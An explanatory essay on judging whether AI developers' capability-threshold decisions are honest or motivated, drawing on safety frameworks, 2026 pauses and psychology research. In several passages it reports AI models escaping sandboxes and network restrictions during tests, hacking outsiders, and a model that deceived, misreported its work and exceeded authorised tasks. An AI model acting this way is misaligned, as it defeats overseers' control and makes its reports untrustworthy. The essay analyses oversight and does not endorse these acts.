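# Telling honest AI risk threshold judgments from motivated ones

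## What a threshold judgment is and how it can go wrong

A threshold judgment is an AI developer's decision about whether one of its models has reached a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised to act. This level is called a capability threshold. The developer makes the promise in a safety framework, a public policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical threshold concerns help with biological weapons. Once a model crosses it, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before going further, or halt. The developer that made the promise usually also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. When that decision is close and favours release, outsiders have to work out whether it reflects honest uncertainty or reasoning biased towards the answer the company wanted.

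METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. The kinds of threshold vary considerably. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers thresholds described in words because it considers the science too young for anything more rigid.

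### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows most clearly how a threshold leads to a decision. It starts from severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff then write a threat model, an account of how a model could lead to such harm, and use it to set two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with only basic training who want to create a known threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021.

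Testing that sentence directly would mean helping novices build a weapon, so testers use stand-ins. OpenAI's experts write questions on the five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. The company runs automated tests of this kind on every model its framework covers. It sets "indicative thresholds" for them beforehand, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached the real threshold. The tests are supposed to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for both. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

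The scores go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) or a laboratory study. The scores alone do not determine the finding, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how far to trust the tests. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. A finding of High blocks release until safeguards are good enough, and a finding of Critical also requires safeguards during development.

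This leaves room for discretion at several points. The test questions may poorly represent laboratory work, the cut-off may be too high, or the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. An operational criterion, meaning a test or procedure specific enough that two people with the same data would reach the same judgment, removes some of this discretion at best.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company relies on analysis and argument instead of fixed tests. Internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases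 a markedly more capable model.

These procedures do sometimes produce an answer the company doesn't want. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and tied release to stronger safeguards. It had paused work on Astra in August, when it thought only that the model might meet the threshold.

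### The frameworks in force in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy appears to be version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. The accompanying Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic describes as less than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 19 the company removed a goal on internal red-teaming that staff had completed early.

OpenAI judged Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. But on August 18, 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said the framework, most of which goes back to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI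 models, and Astra was nearing the Critical threshold.

What has come out since is a series of statements about practice. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 28, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and added that it was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. By the account in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the company now wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts slower releases as the price. None of this amounts to a version 3, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by the start of December. Version 2 is therefore the text to hold it to, with the caveat that its own authors have called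 it out of date. (OpenAI also has a document for Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation.)

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 in December 2025 and may have been updated since. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set them, DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause it. Version 3.0 has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

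### Promises to pause, and who pays for keeping them

Many of these frameworks contain a conditional pause commitment, in which the company promises not to release a model, or to stop developing it, if the model crosses a threshold and the matching safeguards are not ready. In the December 2025 count, nine policies had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. OpenAI's version requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above them but the stronger safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had been done.

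Such a promise takes effect only if the developer judges that its model has crossed the threshold. The developer may lose months if it makes that judgment, but it can keep its word without giving anything up if it judges the same model to be below the threshold. The threshold judgment therefore deserves more scrutiny than the promise.

Anthropic's present commitments add a second condition, about rivals. The company promises to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor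 with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation holds. It also keeps the option of pausing in other circumstances.

Companies also pause for reasons other than a commitment of this kind. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks. HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the step as precautionary and said no incident lay behind it. OpenAI stopped for eleven days in September after a model in training got round its network restrictions. Neither reported reason involved a model crossing a capability threshold, so outsiders can't learn much from either pause about how the company would judge a close score.

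The developer, which would lose out by stopping, usually makes the judgment itself, mostly for practical reasons. Before release, the model exists only on the developer's machines, and a proper test needs a version with its refusals removed, which few companies would share freely. The law has so far accepted this arrangement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them set their own thresholds. The European Union's code of practice likewise has signatories define their own risk tiers. In its own policy, Anthropic favours a different system in the long run, with third parties deciding which safety arguments are adequate.

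A developer loses time, and perhaps its place in the market, as soon as it halts, whereas most of the harm from a mistaken release would fall on other people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, relays OpenAI's complaint that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. The size of this disadvantage is less certain than its existence. Anthropic's shares were up 8% around the announcement of its delay, although one price movement is weak evidence.

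There is also a public-spirited argument against stopping. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This may well be right, but it gives someone deciding a close case a reason to want the model to pass that feels nothing like greed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the outcome depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. For now, whether a model is held back depends largely on the developer's willingness.

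### Five explanations of one announcement

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 tasks, and the developer's policy sets the cut-off at 60 passes. The model passes 57. The developer announces that the model scored below the cut-off, has not reached the threshold, and will go on sale with ordinary safeguards.

A test of this size is noisy. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true pass rate of exactly 60% would score 57 or lower about three times in ten. The announcement is weak evidence about the model and even weaker evidence about the people who made the announcement. At least five different histories could have led to it.

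The judgment may be correct. In that case, the true pass rate is 55%, the tasks represent the danger fairly, and the staff applied the rule without changing it.

It may be an honest error. The true rate is 63%, and the model had an unlucky run, which would happen about one time in eight. The staff followed the same rule in the same spirit and got the wrong answer. (They could also have gone wrong through a badly placed cut-off or a feeble effort to draw out the model's abilities.)

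In another version, the first count was 62. The staff were surprised, so they rechecked the 62 passes, decided that five had been marked too generously, and changed them to failures. They did not recheck the 38 failures for harsh marking. Each of the five corrections is defensible, and everyone involved believes the final figure. This is motivated reasoning, which is sincere reasoning whose standards of evidence shift to favour the conclusion the reasoner wants. The result may still be right if the original marking was too generous, so an outsider who later learns that the model was harmless cannot conclude that the process was sound.

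Deliberate misreporting needs only one change to that story. The staff know that the five passes were good, and they strike them out anyway.

Finally, the cut-off may have been 55 until last month, when the developer raised it to 60, published the new number with its reasons, and then applied it. This is an open change of policy. Somebody who reads only the release announcement will see the same sentence as before, but anyone who compares the two editions of the policy can find the change. Anthropic made a similar change on a larger scale with version 3.0 of its policy, announced in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the current text, the company acknowledges that it once committed to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did, and that it no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. Because Anthropic disclosed the change, critics can call it self-serving,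 and they may be right.

Soft defection means escaping a commitment by reinterpreting its terms while claiming to keep it. Suppose the policy in the example requires the model's "score" to stay below 60, and everyone has taken this to mean the score on its best run. The best run scores 64, so the developer now takes "score" to mean the average of several runs, reports 57, and announces that it has followed its policy. The term "soft defection" applies whatever the people involved were thinking. The case is motivated reasoning if they have convinced themselves of the new reading, and deliberate misreporting if they know it is a dodge. It is not an open change of policy, because the developer still claims to be keeping the old promise. Cases are harder to judge when the wording was unclear all along, because somebody has to decide what it means and an honest person may choose the convenient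 reading.

The bare announcement cannot separate these histories, so an outsider has to look at how the developer reached its judgment. A visible feature of that process, offered as evidence of good or bad faith, is a marker. Five are candidates:

- whether the developer fixed its criteria, and recorded them with a date, before it knew the results;
- whether it applies the same test in the same way from one release to the next;
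- whether it counts an inconclusive result, one that neither establishes a dangerous ability nor rules it out, towards caution or towards release;
- whether it keeps a record of who disagreed with the judgment, why, and what anyone did about it;
- who holds the formal power to make, block or reverse the judgment.

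## The view that borderline judgments and revisions are honest

One view is that honest work in an immature field produces many close calls and repeated revisions. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, has given the fullest defence of this view. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of version 3.0. He is therefore defending his own work, but he has also seen more of these judgments from the inside than most of his critics.

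### The case for revising

Karnofsky made the core of the argument before version 3.0 existed. In December 2024, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the first commitments as a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a rough version that a company releases in order to find out what is wrong with it. He expected such commitments to be "under-explained and under-justified" and expected companies to revise them. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, he argued, and waiting for it might mean tolerating high levels of risk in the meantime. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks, and at whether they list their open questions and eventually resolve them. The date matters, because a defence of revision that appeared only after a disputed revision would look like an excuse.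 (He was already advising Anthropic by then, so he was not a neutral observer.)

Karnofsky went further in February 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy. He argued that people should ask whether each change improves the policy, without presuming that change is bad or harmless. He thought it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general. He accepted that a vague policy leaves more room for motivated reasoning, but said rigid rules also do damage because they hold a company to guesses it made when it knew less.

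Karnofsky's main example is security. The old policy pushed Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and particularly on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a fair bet, but worries that it drew effort away from duller work that protects against more kinds of attack. The higher thresholds were a worse problem, because most people took them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or restrictions that amounted to one.

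Those stakes also weighed on the threshold judgments. A finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have hurt the company badly and, in his opinion, done the public little good, and he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. But he prefers a policy without the automatic penalty, since staff can describe a risk more honestly when doing so doesn't oblige the company to stop.

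This is a good argument for the revision, but it complicates the view it is meant to support. If the pressure was as strong as he reports, outsiders have reason to doubt the judgments Anthropic made under the old policy, and they have mainly his word that those judgments were sound. The new arrangement also has a drawback, because an honest finding now triggers less of a response.

### Why honest judges land near the line

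Developers wrote their thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the relevant abilities. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the concerns behind it were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Thresholds from that period are likely to be vague in places and wrong in others.

Tests eventually saturate, meaning models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them. A model that answers nearly every question on a biology test may or may not be able to help a novice in a laboratory, so the developer needs a harder test to find out. Someone has to choose a cut-off for the new test, usually when the developer already has a model that would score near it.

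*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits OpenAI's changes to the company's own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field". OpenAI now tracks a danger closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. On Karnofsky's approach, a critic who sees this as an abandoned commitment should argue about whether persuasion meets the five conditions and whether the conditions are sensible.

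Steady progress produces close calls. In the earlier example of a test with 100 tasks and a cut-off of 60, chance alone gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. If each release raises the true pass rate by five points, about four releases in a row will fall inside that margin, and an entirely honest developer will make about four judgments that could have gone the other way. Smaller steps between releases would produce more such judgments.

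Karnofsky thinks the uncertain stretch is much wider in practice. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer argue convincingly that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model visibly crosses.

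If these steps are right, and they seem to be, a revision or a close call is not suspicious in itself. But if a developer's revisions or close calls consistently favor it, that needs a further explanation, because honest errors should fall on both sides. Karnofsky's explanation for revisions is that the early commitments came from abstract ideas about what would make risk low, with too little thought about what a company could achieve, so we would expect later corrections mostly to loosen them. This doesn't explain close calls, because an unrealistic demand for safeguards is no reason to expect the model to be weak.

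### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main stated reason for ending its unilateral commitment is a "collective action problem", meaning that what one developer achieves by acting well depends on what the others do. This reason has little to do with measurement. Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone would leave the least careful developers to set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research.

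Version 3 therefore separates the company's own plans, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two can differ greatly. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy proposals with governments.

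The argument holds only if rivals would carry on during a pause and would be less careful. Karnofsky is confident that they would carry on, since he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky still defends acting early, arguing that a company that dropped its promise at the last moment would teach others that such promises last only until they become inconvenient.

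There was also a precedent in METR's original 2023 proposal, which let a developer continue if its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies. To do so, the developer had to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that wording was too strong. He says Anthropic must instead set out in its Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to raise the alarm.

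The collective-action argument is at best a reason to continue after a model has crossed a threshold. It has no bearing on whether the model has crossed it. A developer who accepts the argument can openly say that the model has crossed the threshold and that stopping unilaterally would make things worse, so the argument doesn't justify reading a score generously.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

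Defenders of the companies can also point to cases where a company accepted delays and expense to limit risk. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model on August 7. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to holding back one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Tighter security brought "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

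The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident on September 20, when a model got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and ended the pause on October 1. OpenAI complained of a "real competitive cost" in *People must remain in control of the future* but put no figure on it.

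On September 28, before training had resumed, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference. It had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said OpenAI had to choose between a model that persisted with difficult tasks and one that stayed within its permissions.

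On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company would wait longer if its safety work was unsatisfactory by then. Amodei said the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers losing six weeks "substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

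Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He wants to keep each model from immediately starting work on its successor, in case the cycle becomes too fast to control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, which is more than four times as long as the wait Anthropic has so far imposed on itself.

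### From cost to sincerity

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would have been less likely to make it. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance that a sincere company would make the sacrifice by the chance that an insincere one would. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere developer would pause after a public break-in 95% of the time, and a developer concerned only for its reputation would do so 80% of the time. The ratio is about 1.2, so the pause should barely change anyone's opinion. If the same developers would shelve a model over a private test result 60% and 20% of the time, respectively, the ratio is 3, so shelving the model is stronger evidence of sincerity.

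OpenAI's two pauses look more like the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the August measures to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence about Astra, and the September pause followed another escape. Fear of lawsuits and regulators could have produced both pauses. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the trouble appeared in internal tests and a different model had escaped on September 20. But a model that oversteps its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve it. OpenAI's finding that the first Astra model was Critical is more direct evidence than any of these, because it was a threshold judgment that went against the company.

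Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, which counts in its favour. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on November 9 and made its stock market debut ten days later. Its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may owe little to Amodei's essay. His first essay, in September, had met the same suspicion. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one of the readings in circulation.

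The Tech Trenches post itself includes evidence that weakens the publicity explanation. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors on October 26, in the prospectus for its share sale, as a risk that could slow its progress against competitors. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, even if the exact dates are impossible to check.

Even a wholly sincere pause would not show that a different decision was honest. According to Karnofsky, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds in Anthropic's old policy could have meant stopping for years. A company might willingly accept a six-week pause but resist one that long. Anthropic's decision that same November about its research-acceleration threshold was also a separate judgment, so the pause would not show that it was honest either.

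Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that the overlap between Anthropic's interests and its responsible practices is deliberate. Anthropic wants these practices to attract recruits and customers so that rivals copy them, and under that plan a company can profit from restraint and still be sincere about it. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. One example he has cited is the Mythos model, which the company held back from February to June. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. That description fits the record better than either praise or cynicism.

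Karnofsky's defence requires less trust. Outsiders don't need to determine a company's motives, because they can compare its reports and plans with those of other companies and criticise the weak ones. This works well for a revised policy, since anyone can compare the old and new versions. A score near the threshold is harder to judge on its merits, because much of the evidence an outsider would need stays inside the company.

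## The view that commercial pressure bends the judgment

Karnofsky says he felt heavy pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, but he also says the company's judgments were reasonable. Critics believe him about the pressure but doubt that anyone working under it, however honest, could vouch for those judgments.

People who hold this view don't have to assume that anyone is lying. In 1991 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich pointed out that people ask whether they can believe a claim they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. Some evidence exists for almost anything, and almost all evidence has some flaw, so they usually accept the welcome claim and reject the unwelcome one. A team whose model is tested against a risk cut-off of 60 would therefore ask whether it can accept a score of 57, but whether it must accept a score of 62.

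### How a wish becomes a conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the classic account of the mechanism. In the 1970s, psychologists had objected that apparent wishful thinking might only reflect what people already believed. For example, a student who has always done well has good grounds to doubt a low test score. In reply, Kunda reviewed the experiments and proposed how wishes could influence people's conclusions. She distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate answer, whatever it is, from the "directional" goal of reaching a particular answer. People with either goal may think hard, but those who want accuracy use the methods they consider best, while those with a directional goal use the methods most likely to produce the answer they want.

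The wish may do no more than prompt a slanted question, such as "Am I an extravert?" from someone who would like to be one. Ordinary habits of thought can then produce the bias, because people testing an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. They recall mostly supporting facts and build them into a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer. If it seems good enough, they accept the conclusion without noticing that they searched only part of what they know, or that a different wish might have led them to justify the opposite. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

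An employee of a developer who hopes a model is below a biological threshold might remember the laboratory step that the model got wrong, the lenient marking on the last test, and an earlier false alarm. All three memories could be accurate, but she would remember other things if she hoped to prove the model dangerous.

Some of the evidence for this process is fairly direct. People led to think introversion was desirable recalled introverted episodes from their own lives faster, and recalled more of them. Wishes also seem to affect which statistical rules people use. In one experiment, people who expected each observation to take a lot of effort were more willing to believe that predictions improve steeply as a sample grows, which let them settle for a small sample. A developer deciding whether a model needs a slow and expensive laboratory study faces a similar temptation. But Kunda concedes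 that the participants in that experiment may have searched harder for a rule without searching unfairly.

Her own caffeine study deals better with the objection about prior beliefs. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the danger as serious.

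But people can't believe whatever they like. Extraverts who came to think introversion was an advantage rated themselves as less extraverted than before, but still as extraverts. In another study, people who had just heard social skills praised as the key to business success rated their own social skills more highly, but the largest average shift was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. If biases in threshold judgments are similarly modest, they will matter mainly for models near the threshold. They could lower a score from 62 to 57, taking it below the threshold, but would be unlikely to do the same for a score of 85.

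Vague standards make it easier for people to reach the conclusion they want. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on a trait such as sensitivity, which they can define to suit themselves, than on a trait with a clear meaning. The effect shrinks when experimenters supply a definition. This lends some support to the recommendation in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic replace thresholds described in words with numerical ones tied to risk. The index is a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It rates Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming as solid, so the criticism is of the standard, not the testing.

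### The saliva test and the motorcycle crash

Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran an experiment on unwelcome evidence in 1992. They told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some had been told that a change meant they were ill, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, so only the meaning of the result differed between the groups. Participants for whom the result was bad news waited longer before accepting it and were more likely to repeat the test.

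In a companion experiment, people judged a student from a set of cards and could stop turning them over whenever they liked. Those who liked the student kept looking for something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, Decision Science News reports. In both experiments, what people wanted to believe affected when they stopped collecting evidence, a decision developers also make.

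Repeating a test only when the result is unwelcome distorts the outcome, even if every run is fair. In the earlier example, the model's true pass rate is 63% and the cut-off is 60%. On a single run of 100 tasks, the model has about a 23% chance of scoring below the cut-off. If the staff treat any score of 60% or more as a possible fault in the test, run a fresh set of tasks and accept the second score, that chance rises to about 41%. If they allow themselves two repeats, it rises to about 55%. They can do this without falsifying anything, and each decision to repeat the test would sound responsible.

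Many threshold judgments are more like deciding what is fair than reading a test strip, because someone has to decide what a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" requires. Bargaining experiments are closer to this kind of judgment. In an early study of fairness by David Messick and Keith Sentis, people who imagined having worked ten hours to someone else's seven thought, on average, that $35.24 was fair pay for themselves. When the other person had worked the ten hours, participants thought $30.29 was fair pay for that person.

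*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments based on a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to be the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both sides the same case file. Before negotiating a settlement, participants estimated what a judge would award and what settlement would be fair. The plaintiffs' estimates were higher than the defendants', and pairs whose estimates were further apart were less likely to settle.

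Some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file. They disagreed less and settled more often, which suggests that the bias enters while people are taking in the evidence. A developer's staff already know which side they are on at that point. Babcock and Loewenstein also report that correcting the bargainers' bias can reduce impasses.

### Which decisions the critics object to

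Gallagher applies this view to the industry in the most detail in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 essay written with The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. She says that companies judge themselves by rules they wrote, and that any company that slows down loses ground to rivals that don't. She thinks the results are predictable and does not blame negligence.

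Gallagher objects to how OpenAI handled the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. By her reading of the Preparedness Framework, that finding should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. If they are right, this was soft defection. The threshold judgment itself went against OpenAI's interests, so any bias came in later, when OpenAI decided what that judgment required it to do.

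Gallagher's complaint about Google concerns an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because the mode still ran on the older model, and later said Google had done additional evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which suggests to her that the update had been running on a new model.

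xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. A later model came in at 49%. The exemption looks bad because xAI had only just written the rule. The 49% is harder to interpret, since an honest developer would also land just under the line now and then.

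Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important. Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second, less detailed framework to comply with the law and left its detailed promises in a voluntary policy. It then dropped its main promise to pause. Both steps were public, so they count as open changes of policy, whatever the motive.

She alleges pressure from rivals and investors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 argument that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for enormous training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. On this account, even a company that starts out caring mainly about safety has to behave like one that maximises profit, or lose the money it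 needs to stay at the frontier.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine complaints against Anthropic in October 2026, which thezvi relays. Four concern the company's pace:

- its in-house chip team;
- $500 billion of computing deals;
- heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research;
- the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

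Calvin's list also includes the revised policy and the thinner framework. The remaining three items concern public conduct: a draft federal bill that would override much state law, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders during tests. The list suggests that competition with rivals drives the company, though Calvin leaves readers to connect that to particular judgments.

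The letter is the item most like a threshold judgment. It attributed the hacking to misconfigured tests and said the hacking was not evidence of misaligned goals, a position Anthropic later retreated from. This is consistent with either reading ambiguous evidence in one's own favour or making an honest mistake in a hurry.

Amodei answered that the items about chips, computing and research were ordinary business that predated his call to slow the industry down. He defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. He then gave his own list of choices that had cost the company money. For example, its biology filters block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own laxer ones. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive and doesn't regard them as schemes. He considers Anthropic's safety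 culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

The list is a good reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic cares only about revenue, but a weaker reply to the psychological charge, because Kunda's definition of motivation covers any preference about the outcome, including a moral one. Amodei writes that Anthropic's strategy of raising the industry's standards works far better if the company is at the frontier. Someone who believes this has a moral reason to hope that the next model passes, and moral reasons can distort judgment too. In one set of experiments, people who normally insisted on proper evidence accepted anecdotes when they had a moral motive to do so.

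### How far the evidence stretches

The decisions on these lists include no dispute about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and none of them shows a developer misreading a close result. xAI's exemption for its coding model did involve a numerical limit, but the limit was on how often a model lies, and the dispute was over which models it covered. The critics have shown that companies often settle doubtful questions about their duties in their own favour, which makes it more likely that they settle doubtful measurements the same way. But The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its collection would leave out most cases that a company decided against its own interests.

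The experiments also warrant caution because most were short, small and done on students, with little at stake. Stark and Milyavsky later ran a larger version of the lawsuit experiment, but its 468 participants, from twelve American law schools, were also students. Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias, though. Researchers have found it in practising lawyers, labour negotiators and judges, and Babcock and Loewenstein found it in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Experiments on auditors with a paying client come even closer to a developer's position. Kahan reports in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to the bias too.

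The evidence is also weaker for some kinds of judgment than others. People's wishes clearly affect how they describe themselves and criticise research, but experiments have given mixed results on whether wanting something to happen makes people think it more likely. A threshold judgment involves both kinds of judgment, since staff have to criticise a test and estimate what an attacker could do with the model.

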